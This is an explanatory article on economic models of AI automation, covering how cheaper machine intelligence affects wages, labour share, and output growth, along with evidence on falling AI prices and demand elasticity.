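# Cheap Intelligence and Its Bottlenecks: Economic Models of AI Automation

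## How a cheaper input changes the value of the others

Economic models of AI automation treat artificial intelligence as a fall in the price of cognitive work, one of the inputs to production. They trace the effects on output, wages, and the income of people who own machines, land and chips. Economists developed most of this theory before AI, to study computers, industrial robots and other machinery. It rests on ordinary price theory, in which a fall in the price of one input can raise or lower the value of the others.

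An input is anything firms use in production, such as labour, machines, energy or computing power. In these models, intelligence is cognitive work that a firm can buy by the unit from a person or an AI system. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when the other inputs stay the same. In a competitive market, an input earns its marginal product. The marginal product of labour therefore sets the wage, because a firm that pays less for an hour of work than the hour adds will lose the worker to a rival, and a firm that pays more will lose money. An input's factor share is the part of total income that goes to its suppliers, and the labour share is the part that goes to workers.

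Arithmetic is the usual example of an input that became cheap. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, reproduces an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that by 2006 computation had become about 73 trillion times cheaper than calculation by hand. Accounting and data analysis, which had always needed arithmetic, became cheaper too. Firms also began to use arithmetic for work that had never involved it, and photography moved from film and chemistry to digital sensors. Joshua Gans, with Agrawal and Goldfarb (2016), in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, took a general rule from the case: the value of other inputs "goes up for complements and down for substitutes". Digital camera parts work together with arithmetic, so demand for them grew. Film chemicals do a job that arithmetic now does, so demand for them fell.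 (The three economists wanted the rule for an argument about cheap prediction, whose complement they took to be human judgment.)

The rule does not fully determine the effect on labour. Machines can replace people in one sense and still raise their pay, as a worked example shows.

### Two inputs

A production function gives the output that each combination of inputs yields. Economists who study automation mostly use the constant-elasticity form. With machine intelligence X and human work H in equal weights, it is

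Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use the two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. When σ is near zero, firms need the inputs in nearly fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. When σ is very large, they switch almost entirely to whichever input is cheaper. Inputs are called gross complements if σ is below one and gross substitutes if it is above one.

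When σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 2XH/(X + H), the wage is 2X²/(X + H)², and the labour share is X/(X + H). If human work is fixed at 1, one unit of machine intelligence gives an output of 1, split evenly between the two inputs. With ten units, output rises to only 1.82, the wage more than triples to 1.65, and workers receive 91% of all income. The ten units of machine intelligence together earn about 0.17, compared with 0.5 for the single unit. As X grows without limit, output approaches 2 and the workers' share approaches 100%.

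With σ = 2 the same increase in X leads somewhere else.

| Machine intelligence X | Output (σ = 0.5) | Wage (σ = 0.5) | Labour share (σ = 0.5) | Output (σ = 2) | Wage (σ = 2) | Labour share (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 91% | 4.33 | 1.04 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% |
| without limit | 2 | 2 | 100% | without limit | without limit | 0% |

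At X = 10 the wage has still doubled, to about 1.04, but the labour share has fallen to 24%. The change in the labour share depends on how far the price of machine intelligence must fall, relative to the wage, before firms will employ ten times as much of it. With σ = 0.5 the relative price must fall a hundredfold, so firms spend less on machine intelligence relative to the wage bill than before. With σ = 2 it only has to fall to about a third, so relative spending triples. With σ = 1 the fall in price offsets the rise in quantity, and the shares don't change.

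One economy can therefore have higher wages than another but a lower labour share. At X = 100, workers in the σ = 2 economy earn 2.75, which is 9% of total income, while workers in the σ = 0.5 economy earn 1.96, which is 99%. Workers who care about what their wage buys should prefer the σ = 2 economy.

The wage rises in every row of the table. This is a general result when there are two inputs, capital and labour, and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output. Under that condition, more of one input always raises the marginal product of the other. In *Modeling Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) showed that a one percent improvement in capital raises the wage by s/σ percent, where s is capital's share of income, and changes the labour share by s(1/σ − 1) percent. The wage therefore rises whatever the value of σ, while the labour share falls only if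 σ is above one. Acemoglu and Restrepo thought this model described automation poorly because its assumptions rule out machines lowering wages, and their own research on industrial robots had found lower wages and employment in the places that adopted them.

### A fixed third input

The two-input model is incomplete, since it doesn't explain why film chemicals lost value. A sensor and a roll of film do the same job, and each needs a photographer and a lens. A photographer who already has a sensor gains little from film.

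Labour can lose value when machine intelligence becomes cheap, as film did when digital cameras became cheap. Suppose output is Y = K^(1/3) × (H + X)^(2/3), where K is buildings, roads and equipment, H is human work and X is machine intelligence. One unit of X replaces one unit of H exactly, so the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is infinite. With K and H at 1 and no machine intelligence, output is 1 and the wage is 0.67. If X rises to seven units, output rises to 4, the wage halves to 0.33, and human labour's share of income drops from 67% to 8%. The workers are as able as before, but eight units of work now share the buildings, roads and equipment that one unit used.

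Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, argued that AI systems could multiply much faster than the things they work with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railway network would take enormous planning and slow permitting. If K also grows eightfold in the example, the wage returns to 0.67. Land cannot grow eightfold, so Barnett expected trouble for wages in the long run even if capital keeps up for a while.

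Perfect replacement is an extreme assumption. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, worked out what happens short of it. The model has three inputs: physical capital, which takes a share α = 0.33 of income, human work, and AI capital. Here σ measures how easily AI capital replaces human work. Yango considered a small increase in AI capital while physical capital and hours of work stay the same, and found two thresholds:

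- The labour share falls if σ is above 1.
- The wage falls only if σ is above 1/α, which is about 3.03.

For any σ between 1 and 3.03, AI raises the wage while shrinking the labour share, the fraction of output that workers receive. More AI capital raises output per worker, which Yango calls the productivity effect, and lowers the labour share, which is the displacement effect. The change in the wage is the first effect minus the second. At Yango's preferred value of σ = 2, 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.38% and lowers the labour share by 1.03%, so the wage rises by 0.35%.

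The wage threshold of 3.03 depends on how easily labour and AI can substitute for physical capital. Yango's general formula for the threshold is σₒ/s, where s is the income share of physical capital and σₒ is the elasticity of substitution between physical capital and the bundle of labour and AI. If σₒ is 0.8 instead of 1, the threshold drops to 2.42. If σₒ is below about two-thirds, AI lowers the wage even at σ = 2.

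Yango judged that real economies are well within the range where wages rise. That judgment relies on estimates of how easily older kinds of capital replace labour, because hardly anyone has estimated σ for AI itself. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of developing economies, uses the same arrangement of inputs and links the gain in labour demand from cheaper AI to σ below one. By Yango's algebra, a σ below one is sufficient for that gain but not necessary.

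Some of the difficulty here comes from the word "substitute", which has two meanings that Yango separates. At a fixed level of output, a firm with more AI needs fewer workers, so AI substitutes for them at any σ. But output does not stay fixed, and when it grows, the same AI can raise what an extra worker adds.

Everything so far in the three-input case holds physical capital constant, and given time firms can build more. Herbert Simon took up that longer view in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), and Gans retold the argument in Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019). Simon began with horses. When demand for horses fell, people bred fewer of them, whereas the supply of workers does not shrink in that way. Suppose one unit of a good, with a price of 1, takes a hours of labour and b units of capital, and the interest rate is r. Competition brings the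 cost into line with the price:

w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1.

If a new technique lowers a or b and the interest rate doesn't change, production at the old wage costs less than 1. Firms expand, compete for workers, and push the wage up until the equation holds again. With r at 5%, a at 0.5 and b at 0.4, the wage is 1.16. If b falls to 0.3, the wage rises to 1.37. The whole gain goes to workers, even though the technique saved capital, because labour is the only input nobody can produce more of.

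Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, rediscovered the result in a more general form. They concluded that new technology is unlikely to lower every worker's wage, and that the average wage rises if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. The argument depends on a constant interest rate. Simon recognized this and accepted that a technique needing far more capital could make capital scarce, push up interest rates and lower real wages. In a comment under Gans's post, the economist Ben Moll described work with Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo in which the result no longer holds because the supply of capital is less than perfectly responsive. The disagreement between Barnett and Simon is therefore about whether the inputs that AI works with can expand as fast as AI does, and the answer may be different over five years than over fifty.

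### Tasks

A fall in wages can also come about when machines take over work that people used to do. To describe it, economists break production into tasks, units of work that a person or a machine can perform. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, give the example of a smartphone, which takes design, the making of chips, screens and cameras, assembly, back-office work, quality control, transport and retail. Each task goes to whoever or whatever does it more cheaply. Reduced to one kind of worker and one kind of machine, the model's central equation is

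p(x) = min{ w/ψ_L(x), r/ψ_K(x) }.

Here p(x) is the price of task x, w is the hourly wage and r is the hourly cost of a machine. ψ_L(x) and ψ_K(x) are the amounts of the task that a worker and a machine complete in an hour. If a lawyer costs $60 an hour and reviews two contracts in that time, each review costs $30. An AI system that costs $5 an hour and reviews ten does each for 50 cents, so the machine reviews the contracts. A task is automated when it switches from labour to machines in this comparison. In these models, a person and a machine are perfect substitutes within a task, but in most of them different tasks are gross complements, like the screen and battery of a phone.

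Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 paper has a special case simple enough to work by hand. If machines do a fraction I of the tasks, and people and machines are equally productive at all of them, output is

Y = (K/I)^I × (L/(1 − I))^(1 − I),

and the labour share is exactly 1 − I. Start with three units of capital, one unit of labour and half the tasks automated. Output is 3.46 and the wage is 1.73, three times the cost of a unit of capital. Now let machines take over another tenth of the tasks, the amount of capital being the same. Output rises by 9%, to 3.79. The wage falls by 12%, to 1.52, because workers crowd into the four-tenths of the tasks they have left. If the economy had begun with 30 units of capital instead of three, the same step would have raised output by 38% and the wage by 10%.

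Automation's effect on the wage depends on how much it saves on each task. Replacing a worker who costs thirty times as much as the machine saves far more than replacing one who costs three times as much, enough for the extra output to outweigh the lost work. When half of tasks are already automated, automating slightly more raises the wage only if labour costs more than about 7.4 times as much as the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that the technologies most dangerous to wages are the ones they call "so-so", which are good enough for firms to adopt but only slightly cheaper than the people they replace. They found that automation could lower wages at realistic values. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between tasks, it does so whenever the capital stock is worth between 2 and 6.5 years of output, and the US figure is about 3.

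Simon's argument applies here too. If investors add capital until its rental price returns to its starting level, the capital stock grows from 3 units to 5.9, and the wage settles at 2.28, 32% above where it started. The labour share, which had fallen from 50% to 40%, doesn't change as capital is added.

That last fact separates automation from the two-input example, where machine intelligence became more plentiful in the tasks it already did. Acemoglu and Restrepo call that kind of improvement the deepening of automation. It always raises wages, and it lowers the labour share only if σ is above one. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, and *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) showed that it cuts the labour share of the firms that adopt it whether σ is above or below one. A low σ therefore doesn't guarantee that workers' share of income is safe, because that share also depends on how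 many tasks move to machines.

In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, which assumes that capital is available at a constant cost, automation always raises the average wage, but the group whose tasks the machines take can still lose. In US data for 500 groups of workers from 1980 to 2016, the wage of a group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation fell by 12% relative to other groups. This comparison does not show whether those workers became poorer in absolute terms, because it leaves out gains that reached everyone. Better tools do not always help the workers who use them either. A better drill makes carpenters more productive at drilling, but if builders do not want much more drilling, the price of drilling falls and most of the benefit goes to people who do other tasks. By contrast, new tasks for people raise both wages and the labour share in this model.

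*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, applies the same pricing rule to AI. It sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, as in the first example above, where the labour share climbed towards 100%. In its most extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in all other occupations 34% higher. The result differs so much from the two-input example because the scenario includes automation and a supply of capital that takes time to expand. The paper's scenarios are illustrations, and it does not assign them probabilities.

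### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is an input that limits output however much the other inputs grow. In the two-input economy with σ = 0.5, human work is a bottleneck: with one unit of it, output cannot rise above 2, however much machine intelligence is added. With σ = 2 there is no bottleneck, and output can grow as long as X does. In the task model, the tasks that machines cannot yet do are the bottleneck if tasks are gross complements. For example, even if designing and assembling a phone cost nothing, someone would still have to deliver it to a shop.

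Firms want workers only for what they produce, so Autor connects the idea to wages by asking whether anyone would miss people if they decided one day to stay home. If people perform a bottleneck task, production suffers without them, and the value of their work grows along with the economy. Autor also asks students whether a bottleneck means rising scarcity. It does only if the supply of the bottleneck input stays limited. In the σ = 0.5 economy at X = 10, for example, the wage is 1.65, but it drops to 1.39 if workers who have lost other jobs move in and double H.

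## What it means for intelligence to become cheap

In the examples of the previous section, machine intelligence grew from one unit to ten or a hundred, and its price fell accordingly. AI companies instead sell tokens, which are fragments of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one, priced in dollars per million. A token from a strong model can be worth far more than one from a weak model, so the price of intelligence can fall a lot while the price of a token stays the same. Researchers have therefore measured the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, the price of the best model on sale, and the cost of a finished task. These three have changed at very different rates.

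### The cost of a fixed level of performance

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes work at Epoch AI on five benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. For each score and date, the researchers looked for the cheapest way to achieve that score with any company's model. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Across the five benchmarks, the cost of achieving a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

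The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, and the rate slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye think companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), found that prices fell more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year. In a comment under the Epoch summary, Nils Lehr wrote that part of the fall may come from investors who cover AI companies' losses.

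Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, got a much slower rate from posted prices. Zhu placed 782 models on a single scale of capability, using 4,605 benchmark scores, and fitted the equation

log p = α + βθ + δ_t,

where p is a model's list price per token, θ its capability and δ_t an effect for each month. The change in δ_t is the change in price at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026 it came to a fall of about 40% a year, or between 29% and 59% under other treatments of the error in θ and other sets of benchmarks. The fall happened entirely in 2025, and the index did not decline in the first seven months of 2026.

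Zhu's estimate of a 40% annual fall in price and Epoch's estimate of a 13-fold (92%) fall can both be right. Epoch followed the cheapest model at each score, whereas Zhu averaged over every model on sale, including expensive ones that few people may have bought. Epoch also measured the cost of a whole answer, which is lower for a model that needs fewer tokens, while Zhu's main index measured only the price per token. Zhu's data cover 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's record-low costs, too few to test the 13-fold figure. The difference matters when choosing a price for an economic model. A buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months may see something like Epoch's rate, but the list price of any one model fell by about 7% a year.

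### The price of the best model

A buyer who always wants the best model has saved much less than one who buys cheaper models. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted 60 launch and list prices into three tiers and fitted a constant rate of decline to each. Economy models halved in price every 1.1 years and mid-tier models every 1.5 years. For flagship models, the fitted half-life was 3.6 years, and the fit explained only 3% of the variation in prices.

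That is weak evidence that flagship prices held up. The flagship sample has twelve prices, and Du defined a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a leading model that became cheap would drop out of the tier. Du also applied the definition inconsistently, counting GPT-4 as a flagship but using its $30 launch price as the start of the mid-tier price path.

The same paper reports that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, cost 31.5 times as much per token as other models. This is the average of four quarterly ratios: 83.3, 18.8, 0.51 and 23.4. The first compares OpenAI's o1-preview, at $15, with other models at 18 cents, so it reflects the gap between top and cheap models as much as the difference between reasoning and other models. The 0.51 ratio comes from the quarter in which the Chinese company DeepSeek released its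 R1 model at 55 cents. Du concluded that the premium reflected market power, because no firm could profitably sell reasoning at 55 cents if it were inherently expensive. This argument assumes that DeepSeek was making money at that price. It also considers only the price per token, and reasoning models use many more tokens per answer.

Zhu's data better support the claim that top prices barely moved. New models entered the market at about the price of the models they surpassed, and the average list price of models on sale rose by about 7% a year while their capability increased.

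Firms began paying less per token in 2026. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported that customers of Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, were paying OpenAI and Anthropic 48% less per token in October than in late February. An index from the data firm Silicon Data had fallen by 54% since May. OpenAI and Anthropic had cut prices, but firms had also moved work to cheaper models, and AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) reread stored text at a discount. The average price paid per token falls when a firm switches from a strong model to a weaker, cheaper one, even if neither model's price changes.

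### The cost of a finished task

Firms buy tokens only to get work done, such as reviewing contracts and fixing software. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how much it costs to run a model through a whole set of benchmark tasks. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 essay by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, used these measurements to estimate that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier.

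Zhu could not establish that the cost per completed task had fallen after adjusting for quality. All twelve estimates were compatible with no change, mostly because Artificial Analysis had counted tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. Zhu withdrew a per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper.

The number of tokens a firm uses can rise faster than the price per token falls. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to most companies' models, agents use about fifteen times as many tokens per request as people do. A firm that gives an agent the requests it used to give a chatbot may pay seven times as much, even after the price per token halves, although the agent usually does more.

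Retries and human time add to the bill. Suppose each attempt costs c for the AI and h for the person who sets it up and checks it, and succeeds with probability p. If attempts are independent and the checker always recognises a failure, a finished task costs on average

(c + h)/p.

If each attempt costs $1 for the AI and $20 for human time, and half of attempts succeed, the expected cost per success is $42. A 13-fold fall in the AI's price lowers that to $40.15, while raising the success rate to 90% at the original price lowers it to $23.33. For work like this, better models save far more than cheaper ones, and the total can't fall below the cost of the human time.

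AI succeeds too rarely at some work for its price to matter. In a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Kelly Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own offices. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's capabilities index.

### Why spending rises when the price falls

When the price of AI falls, spending on it rises or falls depending on how much more people buy. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If the price falls by a factor of f, the quantity rises by a factor of f^ε and spending changes by a factor of f^(ε − 1), so spending grows when ε is above one. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect for coal in the 19th century, and investors in AI call it the Jevons paradox. The quantity of AI bought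 has grown rapidly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) put OpenRouter's volume at 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026.

Anthropic's sales growth allows a rough estimate of ε. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, an investor's commentary, put the growth at 13.6-fold, from the company's filing for a share listing. If that growth took a year and the price of intelligence fell 13-fold in the same time, customers bought 13.6 × 13, or about 177, times as much of it. The elasticity is then

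ε = ln 177 / ln 13 = 5.18 / 2.56 ≈ 2.

This estimate is too high because it attributes all the extra buying to the lower price. Over the same period, Anthropic's models improved enough to do work that earlier ones could not. More firms adopted AI, and some of the spending came from competitors' customers. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that a new model can move billions of dollars of business spending from one provider to another within a month. If these changes would have tripled purchases without a price cut, ε is about 1.6, and if they would have raised purchases tenfold, it is about 1.1.

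The 13-fold price fall is a doubtful estimate for Anthropic's customers, because many of them bought its newest models. Using Zhu's 40% fall in the same calculation gives an elasticity of 6.1, which is hard to believe as a response to price alone. Better models and new customers probably account for much of the growth.

Token sales allow a more direct comparison because they record use and spending for the same buyers. The table's figures come from Tunguz and from EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) and *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). The last column is calculated with the formula used for Anthropic.

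| Purchases | Rise in quantity | Rise in spending | Fall in price | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one year (assumed) | 177-fold (inferred) | 13.6-fold | 13-fold (assumed) | 2.0 |
| OpenRouter, early January to mid-November 2026 | 44-fold | 7.6-fold | 5.8-fold | 2.2 |
| Paid tokens, October to November 2026 | 1.79-fold | 1.08-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.2 |
| OpenRouter, latest four-week comparison in November 2026 | 1.39-fold | none | 1.4-fold | 1.0 |

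Spending responded much less to price late in the year. Among Ramp's customers, too, token use kept rising in August and September while spending stayed flat, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending grew by only 1.65% in October. Kharazian also found that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The top 1% of firms by spending pay a median of $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 at the median firm. The estimates for 2026 therefore describe a small group of heavy users, and Kharazian said in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) that these firms were slowing their spending the most. A few months of data are too short to show how firms reorganise around a cheaper input, and a switch to cheaper models looks like a price cut in these data.

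The distinction between an elasticity of 2 and one of 1 bears on the models of the previous section. In standard price theory, the demand elasticity of an input is

ε = (1 − s)σ + sη,

where s is the input's share of costs, σ its elasticity of substitution with the other inputs and η the elasticity of demand for the final product. AI is still a small part of most firms' costs, so ε is close to σ. If the true value were about 2, income would shift towards the owners of AI as it does in the σ = 2 economy, and if it were about 1, their share would hardly change. The Anthropic estimate cannot settle which, because improvement in the models and the fall in price came together.

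### One input or several

All these calculations assume that intelligence comes in units of one kind. The evidence for a common scale is fairly good for ranking models. Across pairs of the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's scale, the median rank correlation is 0.81, so a model that does well on one usually does well on another. Chess puzzles were an exception, with rankings that had a correlation of only 0.10 with the general scale. Zhu had too few overlapping scores to tell whether capability has one dimension or several.

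Economists need to know how much more intelligence one model supplies than another, as well as which ranks higher, because the quantity X in the production function depends on the distances between models. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the order of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old scale and the new. But the distances between models did change, and as a result the annual fall in price shrank from 59% to 32% in the version that takes each capability estimate at face value.

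Prices also fall at different speeds for different work. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on game-based puzzles and 16 to 19 a year on mathematics. The essay *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (2026) treats AI as a source of several abundances, including intelligence, agency and language, each of which makes something different scarce. Abundant language, for example, makes it harder to know whether a person stands behind a text.

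Treating intelligence as a single input has a reasonable defence. The same chips can draft a contract in one minute and debug software in the next, so computing power has something like one price, though an hour of it completes more of some tasks than others. The task model already allows for this, because the machine's hourly cost r is the same everywhere while its output per hour, ψ_K(x), varies from task to task. "Intelligence" is then shorthand for a list of productivities that no single number can represent.

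Models with only one intelligence input cannot show which workers face competition from machines, and they can give a badly wrong estimate of how much cheaper cognitive work as a whole has become. Suppose a firm needs two kinds of cognitive work in equal weights, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If AI cuts the price of one a hundredfold but cannot do the other, the cost of the bundle falls by 70%, a little over threefold. Even if the first kind became free, the cost would fall by only 75%.

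## Why output is limited by the tasks that improve slowest

The firm at the end of the previous section got half of its cognitive work for free but still paid a quarter of its old bill, because it needed the other half too. Economists call the work it still has to pay for a weak link, a task that caps total output because tasks are gross complements. Weak links are central to the Stanford economist Charles Jones's account of AI and growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to choose the matrix and the hypothesis to test.

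The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tasks are gross complements, with σ below one.
2. Machines get better at their tasks faster than people get better at theirs.
3. People go on doing some of the tasks.
4. Output therefore ends up growing about as fast as people improve at the tasks they still do.

Suppose that, in the two-input economy with σ = 0.5, the output of the machine tasks grows by 10% a year and the output of the human tasks by 0.5%. Total output grows by 5.0% in the first year, but only by 1.7% a year after two decades and 0.7% after four. Growth in total output is an average of the two rates, weighted by each input's share of costs, and the machines' share falls from 50% to 14% in twenty years and to under 3% in forty. If σ were 2, the machines' share would rise, and output would be growing by 8.6% a year after forty years. If people kept no tasks, human tasks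 would not limit growth, whatever the value of σ.

### Fixed proportions and Baumol's cost disease

The weak-link argument requires only that replacing human work with machines gets harder as it goes on. With σ = 0.5, for example, adding more of the abundant input keeps raising output, but by smaller and smaller amounts, up to a ceiling. People often think the argument requires firms to use inputs in fixed proportions, but that is only the extreme case, σ = 0. An example of firms replacing some human work with machines is therefore not evidence against weak links.

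The argument resembles Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967. Four musicians need as long to play a quartet as they did two centuries ago, while a factory worker makes far more in an hour. Concert halls have to pay players enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so musicians' wages follow wages elsewhere, and concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. This happens whatever the value of σ, since it requires only unequal progress and workers who can change jobs. But the share of income people spend on concerts does depend on σ. If σ is below one, audiences cut back proportionally less than the price rises, so concerts take a growing share of spending. Baumol concluded that if an economy keeps the two kinds of output in constant proportion, it must move more and more workers into the slow-improving kind, and its growth slows.

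Recent models also let machines take over more tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti combined two forces. Improving machines at the tasks they already do lowers capital's share of income, through the cost disease, and the spread of machines to new tasks raises it. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu had shown in 2024 that these forces can offset each other, which would explain why capital's share stayed fairly stable through decades of automation. But when Farboodi, Koh and Xia modelled machines that improve as they gather data, in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), they found that automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the cost disease and raise capital's share, even when tasks are gross complements.

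### When one input becomes unlimited

The same production function shows how much an economy would gain if it had an unlimited amount of one input. Split all tasks into those that become unlimited, with output U, and the rest, with output R:

Y^ρ = aU^ρ + bR^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The constants a and b are the weights of the two groups. In a competitive economy, the cost share of the first group is s = aU^ρ/Y^ρ, so the second term, bR^ρ, equals (1 − s)Y^ρ. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, and U^ρ shrinks to zero as U grows without limit. Only the second term remains, and if R stays the same, output rises to a new level Y′ with

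Y′/Y = (1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

The table gives the factor by which output rises.

| Cost share s of the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 38 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | 512 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 | 512 billion |

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. If every task that software now performs became free and unlimited, output would rise by 0.9% at σ = 0.3 and by 20% at σ = 0.9. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones put the gain at 2%, using the rule that an infinite amount of a task raises output by the task's share of the economy. That rule is accurate enough for small shares when σ is 0.5, but the gain is less than half as large at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti preferred.

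The 33% row represents cognitive work if such work earns half of all wages and wages are two-thirds of all income. At σ = 0.3 the gain is 19%, which Jones and Tonetti give as 18%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also reports a 19% gain, but from replacing inputs worth half the economy, which matches the table at σ = 0.2.

When σ is low, the first increases in cognitive output produce most of the gain. With σ = 0.3 and a cost share of one-third for cognitive tasks, doubling their output raises total output by 14%, and a tenfold increase raises it by 18.9%, compared with 19.0% for an infinite one. The dispute over whether intelligence gets 40% or 92% cheaper each year would therefore matter little for total output after the first few years. At σ = 0.9 it would matter a great deal, because a tenfold increase about doubles total output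 and an infinite one multiplies it by 38.

The formula holds the other tasks fixed, so it leaves out the effect of replaced workers moving into them. Suppose cognitive labour, other labour and capital each earn a third of all income, with σ = 0.3 between them, and AI takes over all the cognitive work. If the cognitive workers stay idle, output rises by 19% and the wage in other work rises by 78%. If they all move into the other work and do it as well as the people already there, output rises by 48%, but the wage in that work falls by 63% because twice as many workers share the same buildings and equipment. If investors then double the capital stock, output reaches 2.4 times its original level and the wage is 78% higher than at the start.

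So the formula can understate the gain by a wide margin, even at a low σ. How much of the extra gain an economy would get depends on how quickly people retrain and firms build, and retraining an accountant as an electrician takes more than a month.

### Automation since 1950

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the weak-link argument to AI in a paper that circulated in 2017 and appeared in 2019. Its abstract, reprinted in the Technology Policy Institute's *A Future with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), describes AI as the latest form of an automation process more than 200 years old. They assumed that the productivity of machines and people in each task stays constant, and that the pace of automation is set outside the model. Automation then spreads a given stock of machines over more tasks and concentrates workers on fewer. They concluded that bottlenecks could hold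 growth down no matter how many tasks machines did, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti set out to measure what the earlier paper had assumed. They used official US data on output, capital and labour for the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, for agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and for four industries from 1987 to 2017. They wanted to explain total factor productivity, the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contributions of additional capital and labour. In their model,

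productivity growth = g_Z + g_L + s_K × (g_K − g_L).

Here g_K and g_L are the rates at which machines and people get better at their own tasks, s_K is capital's share of income, and g_Z covers everything else, such as better products. The last term is the boost from using machines that improve faster than people.

Official statistics do not record g_L, so Jones and Tonetti calculated it. They began with the effective growth of labour, 2.3% a year, which they derived from output per worker and labour's share of income. Part of that growth comes from automation, because it concentrates the same workers on fewer tasks. In the model this part is at least x/(1 − σ), where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, it comes to 2.4%. Subtracting it leaves g_Z + g_L at −0.1% a year or less. Machines must therefore have improved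 at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce the observed productivity growth of 1.2%.

The calculation assumes that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour, on average, as the other tasks people still do. Jones and Tonetti defended this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do well at tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, and badly at tasks people find easy, such as walking.

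To estimate x, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list at least 100 tasks that were essential to an industry in 1950, still are, and could in principle be done by people. They then had it estimate the fraction of each task that machines did in each decade, and they averaged these estimates across tasks. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

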